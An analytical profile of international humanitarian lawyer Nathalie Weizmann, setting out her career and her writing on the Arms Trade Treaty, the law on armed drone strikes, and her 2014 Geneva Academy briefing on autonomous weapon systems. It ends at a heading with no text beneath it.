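# Nathalie Weizmann: her career and writing in the law of armed conflict

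## Training and career: McGill, the ICRC, Columbia and the United Nations

Nathalie Weizmann is a lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part. She has worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Columbia Law School in New York and the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). Her publications include a 2013 chapter on armed drones and later writing on wartime detention and on aid work under counterterrorism law.

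Weizmann's name appears in the debate on autonomous weapons mainly because of her briefing *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, published in November 2014 by the Geneva Academy, a research centre for IHL and human rights law. It deals with weapon systems that can select and engage targets without a human override. The briefing came out of a wider project on drones and autonomous weapons. The Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* lists three researchers for the project: Stuart Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Weizmann. The Academy also held an expert meeting on the subject with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Weizmann had handled autonomous weapons at the ICRC, but the briefing is not a Red Cross position. The Academy published it when she was already working at Columbia.

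### The law she works in

If an army wants to destroy an arms depot at the edge of a town, across the road from a row of houses, international humanitarian law (IHL) restricts the attack but does not forbid it.

The rule of distinction allows the army to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The depot is a military objective, and the soldiers guarding it are combatants. The houses remain civilian objects even though they stand next to a target.

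The commander must also take precautions, doing what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. This includes checking whether the building still holds weapons and considering whether a smaller bomb would be enough. If the residents are out at work during the day, a daytime strike may be safer for them than one at night.

Even then the attack may be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Stored ammunition tends to explode, so the commander has to count the blast from the depot as well as from the bomb. If the depot holds the shells for an offensive the next morning, the law may allow serious damage to the houses. If it holds a few crates of old rifles and the strike would probably kill the families across the road, the commander has to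 call it off. IHL has no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike isn't unlawful just because it harms more civilians than expected.

International human rights law, by contrast, protects people against abuse of state power at all times, and outside armed conflict it governs the use of force by police and soldiers. If a smuggling gang held the same depot in a country at peace, the police could not bomb it. They would have to try to arrest the smugglers and could use lethal force only where they needed it to protect life. They could not lawfully shoot a gang member asleep at the gate, whereas in wartime an enemy soldier asleep there is generally a lawful target.

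Whether an armed conflict exists therefore matters a great deal, and the test depends on who is fighting. An international armed conflict is between states, and the threshold is low. Weizmann (2015), in *The End of Active Hostilities Versus the End of Armed Conflict*, relies on the traditional reading that any dispute between two states that leads their armed forces to intervene is enough, however brief the fighting or few the deaths. A non-international armed conflict requires fighting of a certain intensity between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. A single strike on the depot can therefore make IHL apply if the depot belongs to a neighbouring state's army. If it belongs to a loose band of rebels who have fired a few shots, there is no armed conflict yet, and human rights law and the country's own criminal law still apply.

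Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in both types of conflict, but much of the rest of the law of armed conflict does not. States wrote the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 almost entirely for wars between states, and only one article, common to all four, deals with conflicts inside a country. A later protocol and customary law fill part of the gap. Weizmann spent some of her time at Columbia on a proposal to close it.

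### Early work and the Red Cross

The fullest account of her career is Just Security's *Nathalie Weizmann*, an undated author profile on a blog about national security law. She graduated from the faculties of science and law at McGill University in Montreal, and from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, a school of international and development studies. She worked in private practice in Canada with Ogilvy Renault, now part of Norton Rose Fulbright. She also worked for several human rights NGOs and for the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints against states in the Americas. The profile gives no dates for her degrees or these jobs, and does not give the order of the jobs. The jobs probably came before the ICRC, since her later posts seem to follow one another closely.

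The ICRC is a Geneva-based humanitarian body that works for respect for IHL. Its delegates visit detainees and raise violations with the warring parties, usually in confidence. Its lawyers also write long commentaries explaining the treaties article by article. The organisation is still revising these commentaries, and its *Interpreting the Fourth Geneva Convention* (2026) concerns a discussion in Brussels on 19 June 2026 to launch the updated commentary on the convention that protects civilians. The commentaries do not bind states, but lawyers often rely on them in arguments. In her 2015 post, Weizmann draws on several of them to work out when a government must release the people it has detained in a war.

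Weizmann was a legal adviser at the ICRC for seven years, at headquarters and in the field. Her 2015 post and Just Security's *Welcoming Oona Hathaway and Nathalie Weizmann*, which announced that she was joining the blog's board of editors, both give that figure, but neither names her field postings. She worked on judicial guarantees and procedural safeguards for detainees. Judicial guarantees are fair-trial rights for people who face charges. Procedural safeguards, such as telling detainees why they are being held and giving them a way to challenge it, matter most for people whom a state or armed group holds without charge as a security threat. She also worked on autonomous weapons and responsible arms transfers, and represented the ICRC in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations.

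The work on the Arms Trade Treaty is the best documented part of these years. A brochure by the ICRC (2013) traces the process to 2006, when the United Nations began to explore whether common standards for transfers of conventional arms were feasible. A diplomatic conference in July 2012 ended with only a draft, which the ICRC then tried to improve. According to *Towards the March 2013 Diplomatic Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the ICRC brought legal and political experts together in February 2013 to go through the main problems in the draft. It also sent an analysis of key provisions, with suggested wording, to Ambassador Peter Woolcott, who was due to preside over the next conference. It is unknown how much of that analysis Weizmann wrote.

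She did present the ICRC's case in public. Shortly before the final conference opened on 18 March 2013, the ICRC's *Why an Arms Trade Treaty is essential* (2013) introduced her as its legal adviser on arms availability. The position she set out had two main parts:

- Before it authorises a transfer, a state should assess how likely it is that someone will use the weapons to commit serious violations of IHL, and it should refuse where there is a clear risk.
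- The treaty should cover all conventional weapons, their ammunition and every type of transfer.

In the depot example, a state would have to refuse to sell shells to an army with a record of deliberately firing on the houses. This was the ICRC's negotiating position, not a statement of her personal views.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a majority vote on 2 April 2013. The ICRC's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) welcomed it as the first agreement to control international transfers of conventional weapons and ammunition. The ICRC did not get everything it had asked for. Where an export is not banned outright, the final text requires a state to refuse it if there is an "overriding" risk of serious violations, which leaves governments more room to approve exports than "clear" would have.

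The March 2013 text also provides the firmest date for her time at the ICRC. She was at Columbia by the autumn of 2014, so she changed jobs between those dates. If her seven years at the ICRC were continuous and the number wasn't rounded much, she started there in 2006 or 2007.

### Columbia Law School

Louis Henkin, a Columbia professor, founded the law school's Human Rights Institute in 1998. The institute combines research, training and advocacy, and its work includes a clinic where students take on human rights projects. Weizmann was senior director of its project on counterterrorism, armed conflict and human rights, and in May 2015 she was also an associate research scholar. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2014–2015*, which covers September 2014 to August 2015, she "continued to lead" this work, so she must have arrived before September 2014, though the exact month is not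 on record.

The most ambitious project she worked on there was Harmonizing Standards for Armed Conflict. She led it with Sarah Cleveland, the Institute's faculty co-director, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, and the Columbia scholar Rebecca Ingber. They wanted to know whether states could apply the whole 1949 Geneva regime to their conflicts with armed groups. Willing states would do this without a new treaty, by making legally binding declarations, alone or with others, that they would treat the regime as their minimum standard in every armed conflict. Their soldiers would then follow one set of rules without first settling what type of conflict they were in, and allies fighting together would have fewer mismatched obligations. The project's steering committee, which included current and former military officers from the United States, Canada, the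 Netherlands and Australia, met for the fifth time in October 2014. The final report was still to come in the summer of 2015.

Governments might hesitate because, when facing an insurgency, they usually want to put captured fighters on trial merely for having fought. The Geneva rules for wars between states forbid such trials for captured soldiers, who are prisoners of war. The project's answer was that states already know how to apply these rules in international conflicts. This is true, but it mainly addresses their ability to apply the rules to insurgencies rather than their willingness.

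Also in October 2014, Weizmann and Cleveland organised a two-day roundtable with the ICRC on non-international armed conflicts. US government lawyers, current and former lawyers for other governments, academics and ICRC advisers discussed how human rights law, IHL and the rules on using force in another country interact. Much of her writing on drones addresses the same question. She also drafted a white paper on how to tell when an armed conflict has ended.

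The Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute lists nine of her blog posts from December 2014 to July 2015, one written with Ingber. Their subjects include reparation for torture, the Saudi-led operation in Yemen, the American war in Afghanistan and the geography of the war against al-Qaeda. Just Security named her to its board of editors in June 2015.

Sarah Knuckey, the other faculty co-director, led the clinic's campaign for accountability over US drone strikes, which included joint letters to the UN and the US government. The campaign was some of the Institute's best-known work in those years. Weizmann wrote about the law on such strikes under her own name, and those posts are a better guide to her views than the Institute's advocacy.

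### The United Nations

From Columbia she moved to OCHA, the part of the UN Secretariat that coordinates emergency relief. UN agencies, the Red Cross and NGOs deliver most of the food, shelter and medical care in a crisis, and OCHA tries to get them working to a common plan and able to reach the people who need help. OCHA also does policy work. A United Nations programme document on humanitarian assistance lists the percentage of response plans that meet established guidance on protection concerns as one measure of success. It also assigns a policy branch in New York to identify new humanitarian problems and build common positions on them.

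According to Just Security, Weizmann is a Senior Legal Officer at OCHA, where she works on IHL as it relates to the protection of civilians and to humanitarian activities. In the depot example, people in OCHA's line of work have to think about what happens to the families across the road after the strike, and whether an aid convoy can reach them. Her article *Respecting international humanitarian law and safeguarding humanitarian action in counterterrorism measures* (2021) discusses one obstacle, the risk that ordinary aid work breaks laws against supporting terrorists.

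The available records place Weizmann's move from Columbia to the UN between late 2015 and roughly the end of the decade, and they don't narrow the date further. Her last dated record at Columbia is the annual report that runs to August 2015, when she was still helping to plan a symposium for that autumn. On the UN side, there is an undated speaker biography from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy. The file is in an August 2022 folder on the institute's website, but another speaker's biography in the same document describes a 2018 book as recent, so it was written in 2018 or later, probably not long after.

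Her current position is even less certain, and it is unconfirmed whether she still works at OCHA in late 2026. Her Just Security profile describes the OCHA job in the present tense. Someone updated that page after April 2019, since a photograph from that month accompanies her list of articles, but the biographical text could be older. The 2021 article went online on 6 October of that year, but its publication date does not confirm that she held the job then. The August 2022 folder is the latest sign of her at OCHA, but it is weak evidence because the biography inside it may be several years older.

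## Armed drones: which law applies and who may be attacked

Weizmann's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law* is a twelve-page chapter in *Hitting the Target?*, a 2013 collection that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, produced with a centre at the University of Surrey. She wrote it while she was at the ICRC, which hosts it on its website. She states at the end that the views are her own, but they are hard to separate from the ICRC's because on several disputed points she reports the organisation's position without saying whether she agrees. She also follows ICRC practice by not discussing actual strikes and by leaving out the law on when a state may use force in another country, since the ICRC does not give opinions on that.

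Weizmann argues that no rule bans drones as such and that existing law already governs how states use them. Jelena Pejic, also an ICRC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, defends the same position more fully in *Extraterritorial targeting by means of armed drones* (2015). She points out that the people who launch a cruise missile may be just as far from the target as a drone crew, and that nothing in the technology prevents a crew from obeying the law. Chemical weapons remain illegal when carried by a drone.

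### Is there an armed conflict?

Which law applies determines how freely a state may kill, as with the sleeping soldier and the sleeping smuggler in the depot example. The difficult cases involve groups that operate in several countries. Weizmann notes that some lawyers see a single conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda across many states. The ICRC decides case by case, and has classified some of the violence in the "fight against terrorism" as international armed conflict, some as non-international and some as neither. Derejko (2026) points out in *Armed Violence and International Law* that international law has no definition of a non-international armed conflict and no formal mechanism for deciding when one exists, which leaves governments a lot of discretion. No court or agency routinely settles the matter, so in practice the government that wants to carry out a strike is often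 the first to decide whether the more permissive rules apply.

In *A Global Battlefield?*, an article Weizmann cites, Lubell and Derejko (2013) argue that a series of drone strikes is unlikely to create the armed conflict that would make those strikes lawful. An armed conflict involves protracted fighting between two sides, and in a pure drone campaign only one side attacks. On their reasoning, American strikes in Yemen or Somalia had to belong either to the war in Afghanistan or to another conflict that the United States had joined, for instance by helping the Yemeni government in its own war.

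### Whom the parties may attack

In an armed conflict, soldiers in a state's armed forces are generally lawful targets. Lawful targets are harder to identify in armed groups, whose members often wear no uniform and may get occasional help from people who otherwise farm or drive taxis. Weizmann relies here on the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which Melzer (2009) wrote after an expert process that ran from 2003 to 2008.

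Under this guidance, a state may attack a member of an armed group at any time if he has a "continuous combat function". The ICRC defines this as a continuous role in the "preparation, execution or command" of operations that amount to direct participation in hostilities. The definition covers gunners and commanders but not the group's cooks and tax collectors.

Everyone else is a civilian, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Weizmann says this covers acts that are spontaneous, sporadic or unorganised, and that meet all three of these criteria:

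1. The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. There is a direct causal link between the act and that harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. The act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

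A taxi driver who takes ammunition to rebels for an attack that is about to start meets all three criteria. If he only delivers general supplies to the group every month, the causal link is too indirect. A robber who shoots a soldier for his wallet fails the third criterion, since he isn't acting for either side. The taxi driver is a lawful target while he prepares for the trip, on the way there and on the way back. Once he stops taking part, he is protected again, so the army may arrest him but may not bomb his house to kill him.

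Weizmann acknowledges in an endnote that some critics find these criteria too narrow and others too broad. One of the critics she cites is Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who took part in the expert process. Schmitt (2014) reports in *Drone Law* that the experts generally accepted the three criteria as customary law. He objects to how the ICRC applies them and to the concept of continuous combat function. A rebel cook, unlike a state's army cook, is not a lawful target around the clock, even though the rebels had no legal right to fight. Schmitt would let a state attack any member of the group's military wing except medical and religious personnel. He also thinks that someone who takes part repeatedly should remain a target between attacks.

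The comparison between the cooks is logically fair, but a state's army is much easier to identify. Where there are no uniforms, a rule based on membership alone relies heavily on intelligence about who belongs to the group, and civilians die when that intelligence is wrong. Schmitt's point about repeated attacks is stronger, because it is odd for a man who plants a bomb every week to regain protection every time he goes home. But the ICRC's test may already cover much of this problem, because he probably has a continuous combat function if he plants the bombs for an organised group. Pejic wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Classifying Battlefield Actors in NIAC* in August 2026 that the classification of those who fight in non-international armed conflicts is one of the least settled areas of this law.

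### Outside armed conflict

Outside armed conflict, these categories don't matter, and a state may not kill someone just because he belongs to an armed group. Weizmann takes the limits from the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force by law-enforcement officials. When less extreme means are insufficient, officials may use force against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a dangerous person who resists or stop him escaping. They must minimise injury and keep the force in proportion to the seriousness of the offence.

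A drone is badly suited to this, since it can't arrest anyone and its missiles are made to kill. Weizmann reports that Philip Alston, then a UN special rapporteur, argued that using drones to target people abroad is almost never likely to be legal outside armed conflict. She doesn't say whether she would go that far.

She does answer a related objection, that human rights treaties may not bind a state where it controls neither the territory nor the person it attacks. She says that most lawyers think human rights law applies abroad, and that customary law prohibits arbitrary killing in any case.

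### A commander in another country

Suppose a rebel group is fighting the government of state A. One of the group's commanders lives in a flat in state B, far from the fighting, and phones orders to his men every night. State B is not at war with anyone. A drone from state A finds his building, where a family lives on the floor above.

Weizmann sets out two views of such a case. On one, the commander "carries" the conflict with him into B, so IHL applies. He has a continuous combat function, and A may kill him in his sleep without first trying to arrest him. The strike may be lawful even if A expects it to kill the family upstairs, as long as it is proportionate. A would still have to take feasible precautions, such as waiting for him to leave the building.

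On the other view, which the ICRC shares, the conflict does not extend to State B just because he is there, so law-enforcement rules apply. State A would have to look for another way to stop him, most obviously by asking B's police to arrest him. His orders threaten lives, so lethal force isn't completely ruled out, but firing a missile into an occupied block of flats almost certainly is. State A could not justify the family's deaths by pointing to his military importance.

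On either view, A also needs a legal basis for using force inside B. Schmitt lists B's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council and, more controversially, self-defence where B is unwilling or unable to deal with the group.

Nils Melzer, who wrote the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, gives one of the best arguments for applying IHL here. In a passage that Pejic quotes, he argues that states designed IHL to regulate armed conflicts wherever they occur, and that the UN Charter and the law of neutrality are meant to keep wars from spreading. Schmitt similarly reasons that IHL classifies a conflict by who is fighting, while the law on resort to force determines where they may operate. Anderson (2014) writes in *Readings* that the Obama administration also held that a lawful target does not stop being one by crossing a border.

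Lubell and Derejko test the idea that distance matters by imagining a rebel camp three miles from the border, then ten, fifty and a hundred. If nothing else changes, they see no reason for the law to change at any particular distance. They also reject the idea that the battlefield follows a person, because then nobody could leave a war. On their approach, the commander could be a lawful target because he is still giving orders, but a former fighter who had moved to B and given up the war would not be.

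The best argument on the other side concerns the risk to bystanders. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011) warned that if a conflict followed fighters wherever they went, the rules of war could spread from state to state. An attack on a wanted man could then lawfully cause incidental casualties among his neighbours in a country at peace. Pejic adds that, by her count, the Fourth Geneva Convention refers to "territory" or "territories" 85 times, and she concludes that states wrote the Conventions mainly for the territory of the warring parties. The law of neutrality also prohibits a state from attacking an enemy soldier in a neutral country just because he is a soldier.

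These treaty arguments are less decisive than they look. They concern wars between states, so they apply to the rebel commander only by analogy. Neutrality law also makes an exception when a neutral state fails to stop soldiers from continuing to fight from its territory. If B knew about the nightly phone calls and did nothing, the same reasoning would bring Pejic's position close to Schmitt's "unwilling or unable" test.

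The commander is running military operations from his flat, which is a fairly strong reason to treat him as a target but a much weaker reason to expose the family to the rules of a war that their country has not joined. A compromise might treat the two questions differently. Daskal (2013), in *The Geography of the Battlefield*, proposes one such compromise, with stricter rules for targeting people away from the "hot" battlefield.

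Lawyers are still arguing about this in 2026. In the Lieber Institute's *The Geography of War and the Nature of IHL*, René Provost, a law professor at McGill, discusses Israel's September 2025 strike on Hamas leaders in Doha. Supporters of the strike argued that it was part of the Gaza conflict. Provost worries that if IHL applies wherever there are hostilities, a party can bring it into a new country just by attacking someone there. He also points out that any rule would apply to both sides. If state A may treat the commander's flat as part of the war, the rebels may do the same with a hotel where one of A's generals is staying.

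### What the crew can see

Where IHL does apply, a drone may help its crew take the precautions the law requires. Weizmann gives arguments on both sides. Video and infra-red cameras can watch a place for a long time, which helps the crew check who is there and choose when to strike. Intelligence analysts support the pilot and weapons operator in real time, so the crew may be less overloaded than a pilot alone in a fighter-bomber. Pejic adds that a drone crew can call off an attack at very short notice.

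But drones often fly high and observe from far away, which reduces the detail in the picture. The intelligence behind a strike may also be wrong, and a long recording of the commander's building is of little use if the informant gave the wrong address. The crew may mistake ordinary activity for something military. Operators can receive more information than they can process, some of it contradictory, or have to supervise several systems at once.

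Some critics also fear that distance makes crews more willing to kill. Weizmann answers that there is no evidence of this for drone operators, and Pejic wrote much the same two years later. This is weak reassurance, because a lack of evidence does not show that distance has no effect.

Before it attacks, a party must use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and if there is doubt it must find out more. Its duty therefore depends partly on its equipment. An army that can watch a building for two days must check more than one that can't, unless the target appears suddenly and there is little time. Weizmann concludes that drones may be the preferred option for some operations if they do help crews take more care.

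She is less convincing on the concern that drones will lead to more attacks. She replies that operators must obey the rules on protecting civilians however many attacks there are. But the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. A hundred lawful strikes can kill far more civilians than ten, and she does not address the total. She does accept that the law can only complement the ethical and political debate.

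Weizmann's account of precautions assumes that people make the decisions. Human operators activate, direct and fire the weapons on the drones she describes. Pejic's article likewise covers only systems in which a person controls the identification and attack of targets, even if the aircraft takes off, navigates and lands automatically. Pejic excludes weapons that identify and attack targets autonomously because they raise different legal questions.

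## Autonomous weapons: the 2014 briefing and its conclusions

Weizmann concludes in her briefing that nobody should use an autonomous weapon system unless they can show that the use would be lawful. She thinks lawful use is possible in simple, static settings. Much of the rest of the briefing sets out existing law and other people's arguments.

Weizmann researched and wrote Academy Briefing No. 8, *Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (2014), in a personal capacity, with a contribution from Milena Costas Trascasas and support from the Swiss foreign ministry. A library record at the Graduate Institute in Geneva credits the 27-page briefing to both women. The briefing came out six months after the first UN expert meeting on these weapons. The Geneva Academy project that produced it ran until December 2015.

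### What counts as autonomous

A warship might have an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it on, the gun fires when the radar detects a missile, without further approval, because there are only seconds to spare. The sailor can stop it at any time.

The briefing deals with weapons that can select and engage targets "without a human override", so, read literally, it doesn't cover this gun. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive does cover it, because it applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains that this category includes "human-supervised" systems, which operators can override.

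The ICRC judges whether a weapon is autonomous by what it calls the critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. If a sensor reading triggers the strike, the weapon is autonomous, whether or not someone is watching. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore classes ship defences like this one as autonomous weapons, along with mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

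Mines have no override, so Weizmann's definition seems to include them. Taken literally, it excludes the ship's gun, while the American directive's definition includes the gun but excludes mines, and the ICRC's includes both. The briefing's discussion was probably wider than its definition, since the ICRC cites pages 3 and 4 of the briefing for examples of weapons already in use.

An override can also be of little practical use. If twenty missiles arrive at once, the sailor still has the button but no time to decide whether to press it. The ICRC's definition is more useful for working out which weapons need scrutiny, because it doesn't depend on whether a human can override the weapon. Weizmann's definition identifies the cases where a mistake is hardest to correct, because nobody can intervene after launch.

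### Force between states, and policing

The UN Charter's limits on using force against another state apply whether a machine or a pilot carries out the attack. The new risk is that a machine could open fire without anyone in government having decided to use force. If an autonomous coastal battery misidentifies a neighbour's patrol boat as an attacker and sinks it, the neighbour has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether this was an armed attack or an accident.

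Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different concern in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. Critics of drones say much the same. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns how governments behave and doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful.

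Policing is harder for a machine because human rights law would require it to judge whether someone threatened life and to use alternatives to killing wherever they were enough. Suppose a robot guards the smugglers' depot after a police raid, and a man runs towards the gate with something in his hand. A police officer could shout, step back, wait or tackle him. Human Rights Watch argued in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that a robot would struggle to calm such a situation because it could not read people's intentions or reason with them.

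Engineers could give the robot a loudspeaker and a stun gun, but it would still have to predict what the man was about to do. An army can at least choose to use its machines where there are no civilians, but the police can't because almost everyone they deal with is a civilian.

### Attacks in open country and in a town

The danger an autonomous weapon poses to civilians depends mostly on where it is used. In open, unpopulated country, nearly everything that a tank-hunting system's sensors identify as a tank is one, and there is nobody nearby to hurt by accident. Schmitt relied on such cases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to critics of these weapons. He argued that a system that cannot recognise civilians is not unlawful in itself, because an army could use it against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

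In a town, the system would have to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, and the difference often depends on how people are using them. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that become targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. A civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front is a target only while the army uses it that way. A machine searching for such lorries could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing families.

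Identifying which people are lawful targets is even harder. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier might understand the situation, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third charging. The ICRC adds the case of someone stealing weapons from a military base, who is a lawful target if he is helping the enemy but not if he is stealing for profit, a difference that a camera cannot detect.

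Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued for these weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). Robots don't panic or take revenge, and they can hold fire until the last moment because they don't need to protect their own lives. Human soldiers do kill civilians out of fear and anger, so this is a real advantage, but only if the robot can recognise what it is waiting for.

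Problems remain even in open country, because an enemy soldier alone in the desert may still surrender, and it is then illegal to attack him. The ICRC points out that a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as an offer to talk. Restricting the weapon to attacking tanks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because there are people inside tanks.

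### A judgement that has to last

On proportionality, Schmitt noted that armed forces already use software to estimate harm to civilians, and he thought people could set limits in advance for a machine to apply. Sassòli thought proportionality was the hardest rule for a machine to apply, because a target's value depends on the army's plans. Those plans change constantly, so someone would have to keep the machine up to date.

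A human commander could instead make the proportionality judgement before launch, but Weizmann's briefing makes clear that the judgement must stay valid throughout the deployment. Suppose a commander releases a system for two days to destroy ammunition lorries near the depot. On the first morning the families across the road are away, and the army urgently needs to stop an enemy offensive. By the evening the families are home and the enemy has called the offensive off. A strike that was proportionate that morning may now be unlawful, but the system is still operating on the commander's earlier judgement.

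The risk that events will upset the commander's judgement grows with time. If the chance were 1% in any given hour, to take a made-up figure, it would be about 38% over 48 hours. This is why a simple, static setting matters so much, since little can change during a short mission in an empty area.

The ICRC takes the same approach in more detail. It treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the system, since that is the last point at which anyone can apply the law. The commander must then be satisfied that every possible strike, whatever triggers it, would be lawful throughout the area and period in which the system operates.

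Some states say commanders should judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts this within limits. If several loitering weapons destroy radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to that operation. If the strikes are unconnected, each needs its own justification, and the commander can't use a valuable strike to justify a useless one elsewhere that kills a family.

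The rules on precautions also require an attacker to do everything feasible to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Once a weapon with no override is launched, the attack can be called off only if the weapon itself detects the problem. The ICRC says that a commander can't use the lack of an override as an excuse. If the commander could feasibly use another weapon that would allow someone to intervene or warn civilians, the law may require that choice.

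### Testing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider how the state's forces would normally use the weapon. They might approve a system for use at sea but forbid it in cities.

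Reviewing an autonomous weapon is difficult if the reviewers can't predict what it will do. Engineers can measure how far a shell lands from its target, but an autonomous system's behaviour depends on what it meets, and no test range contains everything it might meet in a town. After a thousand test engagements without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 330, even in conditions like those in the tests. A system that keeps learning after the tests makes the problem worse, because the army then uses something different from what the reviewers approved. The ICRC says a state must carry out a new review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

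Reviews also depend on the state's honesty, because no outside body checks them. Heyns, in a report included in the ICRC's online casebook, called the process one of "internal introspection, not external inspection". Weizmann's conclusion has the same weakness. If a state only has to show its own lawyers that its weapon is lawful, a careless government could meet the requirement quite easily.

### Who answers for a mistake

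If a machine kills the wrong people, victims and prosecutors have several possible routes, and each has gaps:

- **The operator or programmer.** A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. Someone who programs a machine to kill civilians is guilty, but someone whose machine does so unexpectedly probably isn't.
- **The commander.** Commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A machine can't commit a crime, and it can't be a subordinate in the usual sense.
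- **The company.** The International Criminal Court tries only individuals. National law may allow the prosecution of companies, but prosecutors would usually still have to prove fault.
- **The state.** A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. But injured civilians can rarely take a foreign state to court themselves.
- **A civil suit.** Victims might sue the manufacturer over a defective product. They may have to show that the harm was foreseeable, often in a distant country and against a company with much better lawyers.

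Foreseeability is a particular problem with an unpredictable system, because the less anyone understands it, the easier it is to say that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that operators may not be criminally liable for the actions of a "black box" they cannot understand. It also sees legal obstacles to civil claims against programmers and developers.

Schmitt was less worried because a person still decides to deploy the weapon and can answer for that decision. He is right about the worst cases. If a commander releases a system into a town without knowing what will trigger it, the ICRC would call that an indiscriminate attack. The commander's ignorance is a poor defence because it is part of what he did wrong. But a breach of IHL is not always a crime, and a prosecutor might still fail to prove that the commander meant to attack civilians.

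The remaining part of the gap is the genuine accident, where a well-tested system used in a suitable place does something nobody expected. Ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone going to prison, so this part isn't unique to autonomous weapons, but it could become much larger if armies hand over many more decisions to them.

Heyns suggested in 2013 that states could assign responsibility to a named person before deployment, or split it among several people. They could also install recording devices and review the footage every time a machine killed someone. Others have suggested strict liability, which would compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault, but would not establish whether anyone did wrong. Recording seems the most useful of these remedies because it would help with nearly every route to accountability, but only if the state lets outsiders see the footage.

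### How the conclusion compares with the ICRC's position today

At the time, Heyns wanted states to suspend the development and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules, and Human Rights Watch wanted a ban. Schmitt thought a ban was unjustified. Weizmann's conclusion allows more lawful use than a ban would, but puts the burden on whoever wants to use the weapon.

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. It set out the legal case in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), and the 2026 version adds a summary and editorial changes. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of system outright: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. All others would have to meet strict conditions:

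- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- The rules would limit how long they operate, over what area and how many targets they engage.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Where that isn't feasible, they must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves.

These conditions resemble Weizmann's simple, static settings. The ICRC says that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships and usually under supervision. But it warns that the range of targets and settings is widening. Weizmann and the ICRC differ mainly over weapons that target people. Under Weizmann's test, a state could in principle use such a weapon if it showed that the use would be lawful. The ICRC would ban it anyway, partly on ethical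 grounds and partly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle where the weapon would not create a significant risk of violations.

A ban is easier to check than a promise to use a weapon only where it is lawful, which is a good argument for the ICRC's approach. But if someone built a machine that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do, the ban would keep it off the battlefield. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists, and the ICRC argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers.

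Governments have not agreed to any of this. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding treaty should contain. In November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at a week-long UN conference in Geneva. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with countries agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

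Three days later, Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

Weizmann does not appear to have published further signed work on autonomous weapons, and no known article responds to the briefing at length. The Geneva Academy later published another study on the subject, *Defending the Boundary*.

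## Detention after the fighting and aid under counterterrorism law

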